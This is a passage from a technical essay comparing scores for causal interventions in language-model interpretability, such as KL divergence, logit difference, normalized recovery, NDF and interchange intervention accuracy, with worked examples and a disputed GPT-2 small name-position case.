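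Rounding can make KL divergence infinite. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero in theory, but a computer rounds very small numbers down to zero, and the divergence becomes infinite if the target gives weight to such a token. Wu, Tonin and Cevher had this problem with Pythia-160M, a small open language model, at both numerical precisions they tried. They left KL divergence out of their main results, although the experiments they could run with it led to the same conclusions. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids taking the logarithm of a rounded zero.

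### Choosing a target when the hypothesis predicts only an answer

In a test of a hypothesized variable, KL divergence has no obvious target distribution, because the causal model predicts only the answer "John" and not a distribution over the vocabulary. The researcher has to choose one of several candidates.

**All weight on the counterfactual answer.** If the target gives John a probability of 1, every other term in the sum disappears and the divergence becomes

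$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=-\ln Q(\text{John})$$

which is the loss against "John" again, 3.54 before the swap and 1.35 after it. This target needs nothing beyond the hypothesis, and training methods such as DAS use a loss of this kind. But it demands a certainty that the network seldom shows on ordinary inputs. GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of only 49 percent in Wang and colleagues' sentences, so its average loss on untouched inputs was at least 0.71. A swap could work perfectly, and leave the network exactly as confident as it normally is, without the loss coming near zero.

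The network's own output on the source input can serve as the target distribution only if the source input's own answer is the counterfactual answer. The target's level of confidence then comes from the network itself. On the source sentence about Alice and Bob, the network's output favours Bob, while the position hypothesis predicts John, so the output of a swap that behaved exactly as predicted would be very far from this target.

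The restriction is awkward because the sources that satisfy it are the least informative. For example, the answer to "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a bottle of milk to" is John, so its output is a fair target. But patching from this source doesn't distinguish an activation that encodes a position from one that encodes a finished answer.

The remaining option is to take the target from a run on a third input, which differs from the base only in the hypothesized variable. When the source is the sentence about Alice and Bob, the third input is the sentence just quoted, in which Mary does the giving. It has the names of the base sentence and the position value of the source, so its answer is John. Because the source no longer supplies the target, it can differ from the base as much as the test requires.

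Suppose the logits on this reference input are 1.5 for Mary, 5.0 for John and 1.0 for "them", which gives John a probability of 95 percent. The KL divergence from this target is 3.24 before the swap and 1.14 after it.

A reference run can set a wrong answer as the target, because the network may answer the reference input wrongly. For some causal models, it is also hard to write an input that changes one variable and leaves everything else the same. Finally, a low divergence from the reference run supports a stronger claim than the causal model makes, namely that the swap reproduces the network's normal behaviour, including its uncertainty. A researcher may want to make that claim, but a swap could produce the predicted answer every time without supporting it.

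### Normalized recovery

The reference run also makes the different scores comparable. Normalized recovery expresses the effect of a swap as a share of the gap between two runs without any swap. For any score $M$,

$$R=\frac{M_{\text{swap}}-M_{\text{base}}}{M_{\text{ref}}-M_{\text{base}}}$$

so a swap with no effect gives 0, and a swap that brings the score all the way to its value in the reference run gives 1. Zhang and Nanda always normalize logit difference like this. In their set-up the corrupted run plays the part of the base and the clean run that of the reference. Here is the worked swap under each score:

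| Score | Base run | After the swap | Reference run | Normalized recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer is John | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Probability of John | 2.9% | 25.9% | 95.4% | 25% |
| Logit of John minus logit of Mary | −3.5 | −1.0 | 3.5 | 36% |
| Loss against "John" | 3.54 | 1.35 | 0.05 | 63% |
| KL divergence from the reference run | 3.24 | 1.14 | 0 | 65% |

FLDD for the same swap is 71 percent, about twice the recovery of 36 percent, although both use the same logits. The scores differ because FLDD reaches 100 percent at a tie, whereas recovery reaches it only at a complete reversal. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues' identity swap could count as half an effect under FLDD or a quarter of one under recovery.

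The loss and the divergence score this partial effect higher than probability does because they depend on ratios. The probability of John rises ninefold, from 3 to 26 percent, and the remaining rise to 95 percent is less than fourfold. In percentage points, the remaining rise is three times as large as the first.

Recovery is not meaningful for control swaps, which should leave the answer unchanged. In these swaps, the reference run and the base run have the same answer and nearly the same score, so the denominator of the recovery ratio is close to zero. IIA does not have this problem.

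The broken network from earlier, which gives all three tokens equal logits, would still get a recovery of 50 percent by logit difference, so normalizing a score does not remove its false positives.

### Small denominators and averages of ratios

The denominator can also shrink by accident. Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied how well circuits in GPT-2 small reproduce the model's preference for plural or singular verbs. Their score is the distance of the recovery from 1, so 0 is perfect. Most sentences of one type scored well, but one scored about 20, even though they built a separate circuit for every sentence. For that sentence, a circuit of only 31 connections scored 0.27, and a larger one scored about 80.

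The extreme values came mostly from sentences on which the full network hardly changed its preference between the two prompts, which made the denominator close to zero. When Wu, Tonin and Cevher left out the division, the gap between circuit and network tended to be smaller for these sentences than for the others. They conclude that the extreme values are largely a product of the normalization and not a sign that the circuit has failed.

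Computing a ratio for each pair of inputs and then averaging the ratios makes the problem worse. Suppose that on one pair, the gap between the reference runs is 7.0 and the swap covers 6.3 of it, a recovery of 90 percent. On another, the gap is 0.1 and the swap moves the score by 0.5 in the wrong direction, a recovery of −500 percent. The average of the ratios is −205 percent, while dividing the sum of the effects by the sum of the gaps gives 5.8 / 7.1, or 82 percent.

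Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue for summing over inputs before dividing. This penalises errors less on inputs where the network itself shows little of the behaviour, and it matches most search methods, which also add up effects over all inputs before choosing components.

The sum can also mislead, because an overshoot on one input can cancel a shortfall on another. If two pairs have equal gaps and a swap covers half of one gap and one and a half times the other, the total is 100 percent. Averaging the two ratios also gives 100 percent, so avoiding this cancellation requires averaging the absolute errors.

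Both ways of averaging are in use. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) computes recovery for each pair of prompts and averages the results. It then reports the smallest circuit that reaches 85 percent recovery, so the averaging method can change the result. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also define recovery as an average of ratios, which they call "counterfactual effect recovery". They warn that the denominator can be close to zero and that values can be far above 1 or below 0, and they point to a bounded alternative.

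### A bounded alternative

That alternative comes from Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, who look for the circuit behind a network's answer to a single question. A single question leaves nothing to average over, so an unstable ratio is a bigger problem for them than for someone studying thousands of IOI sentences. Their score, normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF), measures how far the recovery $R$ lies from 1 and cuts the distance off at 1:

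$$\mathrm{NDF}=1-\min\big(|1-R|,\,1\big)$$

A recovery of 1 gives an NDF of 1. Recoveries of 0.7 and 1.3 both give 0.7, and any recovery at or below 0 or at or above 2 gives 0.

Wu and Barez tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice marketing questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The underlying score is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. They give three examples:

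| Question | Full network | Full network, corrupted question | Circuit | Recovery | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1 the gap between the two reference runs is only 0.12, and the circuit overshoots the full network by 0.14, so the recovery is above 2. On question 2 the network does better on the corrupted question than on the real one. This reverses the scale, so a circuit that performs worse than the network gets a recovery above 1. On question 3 the circuit does far worse than the network does even on the corrupted question.

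For IOI the choice matters little, because most recoveries fall between 0 and 1. On 152 astronomy questions from MMLU, the average recovery fluctuated so much as the circuits grew that it was hard to tell whether larger circuits were better. The average NDF was stable enough to make that comparison.

Wu and Barez also tested whether NDF predicts how useful a circuit is for reducing bias. For each of 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a gender bias, they compared the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF out of ten. Removing the gender-related features found in the highest-NDF circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the lowest. This shows that NDF is informative about a circuit, but they did not run the same comparison with the unbounded ratio.

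Because each question's NDF is cut off at 0, a score of 0 can mean that the circuit had no effect, pushed the output the wrong way, or overshot by more than the whole gap. The cutoff also prevents bad results from offsetting lucky ones in the average. Circuits that Wu and Barez assembled at random had an average NDF of 0.1 to 0.2, so chance level is above 0 and a reader needs the random baseline to judge a low score.

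NDF also keeps the small denominator and only limits its effect on the score. The circuit on question 1 missed by 0.14 and scored 0, while the one on question 2 missed by 0.08 and scored 0.68. If the gap on question 1 had been 0.43, as on question 3, the same miss would have scored about 0.67. An average of NDF gives question 1 as much weight as any other question, whereas Wu, Tonin and Cevher's sums would give it very little.

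Penalizing overshoot makes sense for a circuit, which is supposed to reproduce the network's behaviour, but it is harder to justify in a test of a variable. If a swap makes the network prefer John more strongly than it does on the reference input, the output still agrees with the causal model's prediction, so the hypothesis gives no reason to lower the score.

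## Why the scores rank the same interventions differently

With two candidate answers, each swap produces one margin, and a researcher who tests many pairs has to reduce a list of margins to a single figure. If $m_i$ is the margin on pair $i$ and there are $n$ pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[m_i>0],\qquad \bar m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}m_i$$

IIA is the share of margins that are positive, and the logit difference score $\bar m$ is the average of all the margins. A very large margin on one pair can make up for small negative margins on many others in $\bar m$, but not in IIA, which depends only on the sign of each margin.

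Suppose swap A gives a margin of +0.2 on every pair, while swap B gives +6 on 45 percent of the pairs and −1 on the rest.

| Score | Swap A | Swap B | Better swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 100% | 45% | A |
| Average margin | 0.20 | 2.15 | B |
| Average probability of the counterfactual answer | 55% | 60% | B |
| Average loss against the counterfactual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | A |

Swap A scores better than swap B on IIA and also on the loss, which is a graded score. The loss barely falls further once the counterfactual answer is well ahead, so swap B's margins of +6 cannot offset its failures.

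A positive average margin guarantees only that at least one pair has a positive margin. If no margin exceeds $M$, IIA must be at least $\bar m/M$, which is 36 percent for swap B. IIA depends on the spread of the margins as well as their average. If the margins are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, IIA is 98 percent. Doubling the mean to 2 but raising the standard deviation to 4 lowers IIA to 69 percent.

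Swap A is better evidence that the network uses the variable on all inputs, because swap B fails to produce the predicted answer more than half the time. But the 45 percent of cases where B succeeds may have something in common. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that IIA does not show how the failures are spread over the inputs, and proposes a method for finding subsets on which every swap gives the predicted answer. If swap B always works when the repeated name comes second, for example, the place probably carries the variable on those inputs. A researcher who finds such a subset by looking at the results should test it on fresh pairs.

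### Effects spread over several components

Suppose three attention heads each carry a third of the variable. The margin on the base input is −3, and swapping any one head adds 2, so the margin is −1 after one swap, +1 after two and +3 after three. The average margin rises by the same amount each time, while IIA goes from 0 to 100 percent at the second swap and stays there. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that threshold scores can make real contributors look unimportant, or give all the credit to whichever one pushes the output past the threshold. Here the credit would go to whichever head the researcher swapped second.

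In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured a partial contributor of this kind in four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that judged whether short factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for much of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to the values they take on a matched statement with the opposite truth value, which is an ordinary interchange intervention. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping a single neuron lowered the margin in favour of the right verdict, summed over a true statement and its false partner, from 7.78 to 3.67. Across the four models, the swap removed between 53 and 57 percent of the margin.

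On average, swapping these neurons removed a little over half of the original verdict's lead, but a count of changed verdicts would probably have recorded mostly failures. Such a low IIA would be fair evidence against the claim that the variable sits entirely in these neurons, but it would not show that they have nothing to do with the variable. Swapping all the suspected contributors together would test whether they carry the whole variable.

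### Backup components

Some networks compensate for a disturbed component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite it for the estimate that this compensation restores about 70% of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found that the repair was incomplete and left a small but noticeable change in the logits.

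Partial repair by other components can turn a successful swap into a failed one, changing its IIA score from 1 to 0. If the base margin is −3.5 and the swap alone would add 5, the margin becomes +1.5 and the swap succeeds. If other components undo 70 percent of that effect, the margin is −2.0 and the swap fails, but the logit difference still changes by 1.5.

Graded scores can also miss most of a component's effect when other components can back it up. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Restoring one head, which copies the correct name, in an otherwise corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting the same head in an otherwise clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. The researchers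 attribute the gap to interactions with the rest of the network, which supplies much of the same effect when it runs on the clean prompt. Both rankings used the logit difference, so the change in rank came from the direction of the patch.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a different account of backups, in which nothing switches on to repair the damage. They tested 81 neurons and other directions that read from the key neurons, and 68 responded in rough proportion to how far the researchers had moved the key neurons. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights, which push against the key neurons' signal in the undisturbed network and push less as that signal weakens. The effect on scoring is the same, since part of the swap's effect disappears before it reaches the output.

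A swap that fails because of backups is evidence against a causal model in which the variable affects the output only through the chosen place, but it doesn't show that the place lacks the variable. Before giving up on the hypothesis, the researcher can swap the backups too, or patch in the opposite direction.

### Very large margins

If swap C gives a margin of +30 on one pair in a hundred and −0.1 on the other 99, its average margin is about 0.2, the same as swap A's, but its IIA is 1 percent. IIA is the better score to judge by here, because the network did not give the predicted answer on 99 of the pairs. A histogram of the margins, or just their median, would reveal the outlier.

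Margins can also be large because a search has made them large. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares directions learned by DAS with a swap of the whole state at the same place. At the last state before the output, swapping the whole vector reproduces the network's output on the source input. On a set of movie-review sentences, one direction learned there in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the log odds about three times as far as the whole-state swap did.

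Swapping part of a state can have a larger effect than swapping the whole state, because the other parts may have opposite effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole state. If the whole swap adds 2 to the margin, one direction could add 6 while the rest subtracts 4. The usual training loss for DAS rewards larger effects, so DAS tends to find such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole-state swap instead, most of the excess disappeared.

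They also checked whether accuracy reflects the excess, counting a swap as correct when the counterfactual answer scored higher than the base answer. At the last state before the output, DAS moved the log odds further than the whole-state swap did in 1,103 combinations of model and task. DAS had significantly higher accuracy in 555 of them and significantly lower accuracy in 13. In 317, both methods were right on every pair, so their accuracies were equal although their margins differed.

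When a learned swap produces a larger margin than swapping the whole state, the excess is not additional evidence for the variable. Accuracy doesn't show this excess when both swaps are perfectly accurate, but it can when they aren't. Reporting the whole-state swap next to the learned one helps with either score. This comparison assumes that the whole-state swap should produce the predicted answer, which is not true when the source also differs from the base in other variables.

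### Networks with little confidence

Swap A's margin of +0.2 could mean full recovery or about half, depending on the network's normal margin. If the network normally favours the right answer by 0.2, the swap has completely reversed its preference, and normalized recovery is 100 percent. If it normally favours the right answer by 6, the swap has moved the margin from -6 to +0.2, and recovery is 6.2 / 12, or 52 percent. IIA is 100 percent in both cases.

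In the low-confidence network, almost any disturbance could change the answer. A swap that adds 0.4 to the margin would flip every answer there and none in the confident network. But random disturbances should push the margin the wrong way about as often as the right way, so a swap is unlikely to produce the predicted answer on every pair by chance. If swaps along random directions score near chance, the hypothesis remains plausible. If they score almost as well as the learned direction, the high IIA comes mostly from the network's low confidence.

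Conversely, accuracy can miss an intervention's effect when the network is very confident or nearly always wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports both cases in GPT-2 small, which got none of 200 arithmetic problems right and 99.5 percent of a simple copying task. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems could not fall any further. On the copying task, switching off a head could greatly reduce the network's confidence without changing any of its top answers, so the researchers chose and validated heads by log-probability.

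### When a third answer wins

When IIA compares all tokens, a swap that puts John ahead of Mary still counts as a failure if a third token has a higher logit than both. If we redefine the margin as the logit of the counterfactual answer minus the highest logit among all other tokens, IIA over the whole vocabulary is again exactly the share of positive margins, and the average margin is never higher than before.

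If the hypothesis is only about the choice between the two names, a third token scoring highest after the swap need not change the conclusion, particularly if that token often beats the correct name on ordinary inputs. If the third token wins only after the swap, the swap has probably disturbed something besides the variable. How much the swap should then count as a success depends on what that token is.

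### Gentle and severe swaps in an MNIST network

Whether the scores disagree can also depend on how much of the state a swap replaces. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 512 units that recognizes MNIST handwritten digits with over 98 percent accuracy. Asiaee built smaller versions that keep only some of the units in the second hidden layer, and treated each one as a proposed explanation of the original.

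For each test, Asiaee ran both networks on one image and gave every retained unit a fixed probability $p$ of receiving its value from a second image, swapping the same units in both networks. Asiaee then compared the outputs using three measures of disagreement: whether the predicted digits differed, the KL divergence, and the L2 distance (the straight-line distance between two vectors). The KL divergence and L2 distance were clipped, so values above a maximum counted as the maximum. Fidelity is 1 minus the average disagreement, so with the first measure it is IIA.

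At $p=0.05$, $0.1$ and $0.2$, all three scores were between 0.94 and 0.99, and their confidence intervals overlapped. At $p=0.5$, exact match was 0.674 and clipped KL was 0.578, and the intervals no longer overlapped.

This shows that the choice of score can decide whether an explanation passes a fixed threshold such as 0.6, but it is weaker evidence about how the scores rank explanations. A KL fidelity of 0.578 and an exact-match fidelity of 0.674 are in different units, and the two scores could still rank a set of explanations in the same order. Agreement at low $p$ is also to be expected, because swapping a few units barely changes most outputs and leaves every score close to its maximum.

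The severity of the swaps mattered far more than the choice of score. Keeping the 256 units whose activations varied most gave an IIA of 0.990 at $p=0.1$ and 0.689 at $p=0.5$. Each figure describes a different set of interventions, so neither is the "true" fidelity of the smaller network. A reported IIA means little without a description of how the researcher chose the swaps.

### How many swaps a score needs

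Scores can also disagree because a sample of pairs happened to favour one swap. For a score that always lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent tests that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating IIA to within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes $3.69/0.005$, or about 738 swaps. Estimating it to within 1 point takes about 18,400 swaps, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin of error.

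The bound is conservative. It doesn't use the fact that each swap scores exactly 0 or 1, and Asiaee notes that exact binomial intervals are available for such data. Under the usual normal approximation, estimating IIA to within 5 points takes about 385 swaps when the true IIA is 50 percent and about 73 when it is 95 percent. Another common approach is to resample the test set many times. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) used 10,000 resamples to compute 95 percent intervals for its intervention accuracies.

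All of these calculations assume that the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. Someone who checks the score as results come in and stops when it looks good will overstate it. Asiaee's simplest remedy is a wider interval that stays valid however often the researcher looks. With that interval, the 5-point precision takes about 4,200 swaps instead of 738.

The logit difference needs an extra step because it has no upper limit. An untested pair could always have a margin large enough to shift the average, so no finite sample can bound the error without some assumption about the margins. If the margins are known to lie between −10 and +10, the formula applies after dividing them by the range of 20. Estimating the average margin to within 0.2 would then take about 18,400 pairs, so a researcher relying on this bound alone would need roughly that many to tell swap A's average from zero.

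Asiaee suggests clipping the score to a fixed range or making statistical assumptions about how often extreme values occur. He defends clipping by arguing that extreme values may come from internal states the network never normally reaches. Clipping also changes what is being measured. If we clip swap C's margins at ±5, its average drops from +0.20 to −0.05. Setting negative normalized recoveries to 0 tends to raise the average, since recoveries of −50 and +50 percent then average 25 percent instead of 0.

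Hoeffding's bound uses only the range of a score, but many real scores vary much less than their range allows. Asiaee also used a method that places imaginary bets against each possible value of the average. At 95 percent confidence, the interval excludes a value once the bettor has multiplied the initial stake by 20. The bettor's money grows faster when the scores vary little, and the interval stays valid when it is checked repeatedly.

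| Claim to certify | Tests with Hoeffding-style intervals | Tests with betting intervals |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 256 units with the most varied activations, IIA at least 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
| MNIST, 256 units made by merging, IIA at least 0.95 | 9,849 | 342 |
| GPT-2 small, 13-head IOI circuit, average recovery at least 0.90 | 1,875 | 102 |

The MNIST figures are for $p=0.1$. In cases like these, low variance cut the number of tests needed by a factor of about 10 to 30, which matters when every test is a full run of a large model.

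Comparing two explanations on the same swaps can also reduce the variance. Asiaee compared merged units with randomly chosen ones at $p=0.5$ and found a difference of 3.3 points. The margin of error was 6.7 points for the Hoeffding-style interval and 1.6 points for the betting interval, so only the betting interval excludes zero.

Sampling error may explain a narrow disagreement between two scores, but it doesn't explain their disagreement over swaps A and B. With 738 pairs, the standard error of B's average margin is about 0.13, far below the gap of 1.95 between the two averages. The IIA gap of 55 points is also too large to be sampling error. Speed of convergence gives little reason to choose one score over another, since *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) found that no score needed substantially more sampled interventions to converge than the others.

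### Do the scores agree once the hypothesis is complete?

Heimersheim and Nanda expect that "all metrics should agree" on a finished hypothesis because they think confirmation has a nearly yes-or-no outcome. They are referring to tests of a complete circuit, in which the researcher patches many components at once.

The scores agree almost by definition at the extremes. If a swap brings every pair to the output of its reference run, recovery is 100 percent, the KL divergence from the reference run is zero, and IIA equals the network's accuracy on the reference inputs. If a swap does nothing, every score stays at its baseline. The scores can still diverge when IIA is 100 percent. Swap A has that IIA, but its recovery would be only 52 percent in a network that normally leads by 6.

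Real confirmation experiments usually end somewhere between these extremes. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 26 heads, is among the best-studied circuits. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched corrupted states into all the heads outside it, the logit difference fell by 1.44. If it started near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, it fell by about 40 percent, to about 2.1. Most answers would probably not change, so the circuit would look nearly complete by accuracy but far from complete by logit difference.

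The expectation is still useful. If scores disagree at the confirmation stage, the hypothesis is probably incomplete, and checking the five causes above may show what it lacks. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the scores are computed from the same logits and can share the same error. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found pairs of circuits that KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked in the wrong order.

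Some researchers now decide in advance that graded scores must agree. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of how audio-language models judge cognitive impairment, compared the effects of switching off selected parts of the models with the effects of switching off matched random parts. A selection counted only if it stood out from the random ones on both the probability shift and the change in log odds. The study also reported the share of flipped answers but did not use it to decide which selections counted. Requiring both graded scores guards against picking whichever gives the better result, though an intervention that changes no answers could still pass.

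The scores can also agree during exploration, where Heimersheim and Nanda expect the choice of score to matter most. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of single heads and neurons from an instruction-tuned model into its base model to find which components make the tuned model follow an instruction such as writing only in capital letters. One score measured how closely an internal state in a middle layer pointed along a direction associated with following the instruction. The other was the KL divergence over the output vocabulary.

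On Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores produced nearly identical maps of important components for the capital-letters task, and their top 20 heads and top 200 neurons overlapped heavily. The agreement is informative because one score comes from the middle of the network and the other from its output. But the comparison covers one task in one model, and both scores are graded, so neither has a threshold that could hide a partial contributor. Sun and colleagues did not include exact match in this comparison.

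## A disputed case: name position in GPT-2 Small

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues swapped activations along a single direction in GPT-2 small and got an FLDD of 46.7 percent and an interchange accuracy of 4.2 percent. The developers of DAS replied that they had found nothing with this swap. Both sides worked on the same model and task, and each published enough numbers to check the other's argument.

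### Three candidate directions

Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small solves IOI. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream at the final token. Heads in layers 9 to 11, the name movers, use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues looked there because they suspected that a search could find the position signal where the model doesn't use it.

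"First or second" has only two values, so one direction could hold it. They tried three:

- a direction that DAS learned in the 3,072 hidden units of the layer 8 MLP
- a direction that DAS learned in the residual stream just after layer 8
- a direction in the same residual stream that they calculated from the name movers, namely the one that most strongly shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other

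They trained on half of their 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places with two sentence templates, and tested on the other half with a third template. In each test pair, the base and source inputs differed only in name order, for example "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". Mary is the right answer to both. The repeated name, John, is listed second in one sentence and first in the other, so swapping the position should make the network answer John. Swapping a representation of the answer itself would leave the output as Mary. Every test swap of position should therefore change the answer, and a swap with no effect scores 0 on both measures.

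| Swapped part | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part that later layers cannot read | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
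| Its part that the name movers cannot read | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Its part that the name movers can read | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| Its part that the name movers cannot read | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The two scores rank these eleven swaps in the same order, apart from ties at zero accuracy. The correlation between the columns is about 0.97, but the swaps aren't independent of each other, so that figure is weak evidence that the scores agree. The argument that followed was about how to read the second row, not which swap worked best.

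### The case for FLDD

Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD to accuracy because networks often spread one signal over several components. Four heads write the position signal and three others do most of the reading, so replacing one contributor may well leave the answer unchanged. They argue that a component that consistently halves the logit difference is significant even if its accuracy is near zero, because three such components together would change the answer.

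If the effects are additive, three cuts of 46.7 percent would turn Mary's average logit lead of about 3.5 into a lead of 1.4 for John, or odds of about 4 to 1. Two cuts would leave Mary ahead by 0.2.

Adding the components' effects assumes that each component shifts the logit difference by the same amount whatever the others do, which is doubtful here. The name movers read the signal through softmax attention, so the same change in the signal can have a large effect when attention is evenly split and little effect once attention has settled on one name. Two components may also supply the same signal redundantly, and backup heads may undo part of a change. Makelov and colleagues did not swap three such components together. Their residual-stream results are closer to such a test, because the residual stream collects the outputs of all earlier components. Swapping one direction there changed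 most answers.

The 46.7 percent also looks odd next to Wang and colleagues' experiment. When they reversed the position signal in all four writing heads at once, the FLDD was 128 percent, or 32 percent per head if the effects added up. By that estimate, the MLP direction moved the output more than an average writing head would, although the MLP as a whole contributes almost nothing to the task. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sentences, but Makelov and colleagues thought the MLP result was misleading for related reasons.

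### A pathway that is normally inactive

Their explanation is easiest to follow in a toy network that copies its input and has three hidden units. The first holds the input but does not affect the output. The second is always 0, but its output weight is 2. The third also holds the input, and its output weight is 1.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction that mixes the first two units equally spreads the difference of 4 in the first unit evenly over both, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's. The swap looks like a complete success, but the third unit, which normally carries the signal, still holds the base value. The output changed because of the second unit, which is 0 on every ordinary input.

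Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. It requires one direction in which activations differ between the inputs without affecting the output, and another in which a change would affect the output but ordinary inputs never cause one. An MLP's hidden layer has more than enough dimensions for both. The layer 8 MLP maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 numbers in the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on anything later.

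The learned MLP direction is split roughly equally between a readable and an unreadable part. Removing the unreadable part cut the FLDD from 46.7 to 13.5 percent, although that part has no effect on its own. Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer. For the learned residual direction, removing the part that the name movers can't read only lowered the FLDD from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.

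They also ran a second MLP with random weights alongside the real one and trained a direction on its hidden units. Swapping along this direction changed the random MLP's output, and they added that change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference more than the original direction did. A random MLP can't have learned anything about names, so the result suggests the original direction's effect comes from the MLP's location between the writers and the readers.

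Letting DAS use 100 directions instead of one didn't remove the problem. In the MLP, the FLDD rose to 62 percent and the accuracy to 13 percent. When Makelov and colleagues separated the readable and unreadable parts, so that one could no longer drive the other, the scores fell to 17 and 2 percent. The same separation left the residual stream's scores nearly unchanged, at 200 and 86 percent.

They also discuss another possible reading, that the MLP might contain two sets of directions that both carry the position and whose effects cancel out, so that swapping only one set reveals a real signal. They think this unlikely, partly because of the random weights and partly because the same construction should work in almost any MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the computation.

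### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider such effects facts about how networks represent things, and think a substantiated case would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

They also doubt that the MLP experiment found an effect worth explaining. GPT-2 Small gets about 92 percent of these sentences right, and several of the same researchers had reached about 85 percent IIA on Alpaca, so they read the experiment's 4 percent IIA as "a failure to find any relevant structure". The FLDD of 46.7 percent doesn't change their minds, because FLDD can be large even when the swap barely changes the network's behavior. For example, if the swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50 percent.

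They also object to the test for an inactive pathway. In the toy network, they apply it to the third hidden unit, which clearly carries the signal. Removing the part of that unit's direction that the output weights cancel leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject the third unit.

That result depends on the length of the vector, which is about 0.45. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. Rescaling the vector to that length turns the hidden units into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their point. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because its readable part points the same way. The toy network is too small to show whether the test works, because it has one output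 number and so reads only one direction. The MLP has 768 readable dimensions, which leave much more room for a difference.

### Is the near-tie a fair example?

The 0.505 example is correct arithmetic. It differs from the actual swap in how far ahead the right name was to begin with.

| | Odds of right name before | Odds after | Right name's share before | Share after | FLDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
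| Example in the reply | 1.02 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 | 50.5% | 50.25% | 50% |
| MLP swap, at the average lead | 33 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 | 97% | 87% | 46.7% |

The shares cover only the two names. Makelov and colleagues give an average logit lead of about 3.5 in their main text and about 3.3 for the test sentences. With the smaller lead, the odds would fall from 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. These are typical values, not exact results, because the FLDD is an average over pairs and the leads vary. But GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in about 99 percent of sentences, so near-ties were probably rare.

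So the swap cut the odds by a factor of five, which is a substantial change in the network's output and is poorly described as a near-tie. But Wu and colleagues are right that FLDD can't distinguish the two rows of the table. A reader who sees only "46.7 percent" can't tell whether the network started at 33 to 1 or 1.02 to 1. Reporting the lead before and after the swap removes the ambiguity.

They are also right that behaviour hardly changed, if behaviour means the top answer. About 96 percent of the swaps did not produce John.

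### An average above 100 percent

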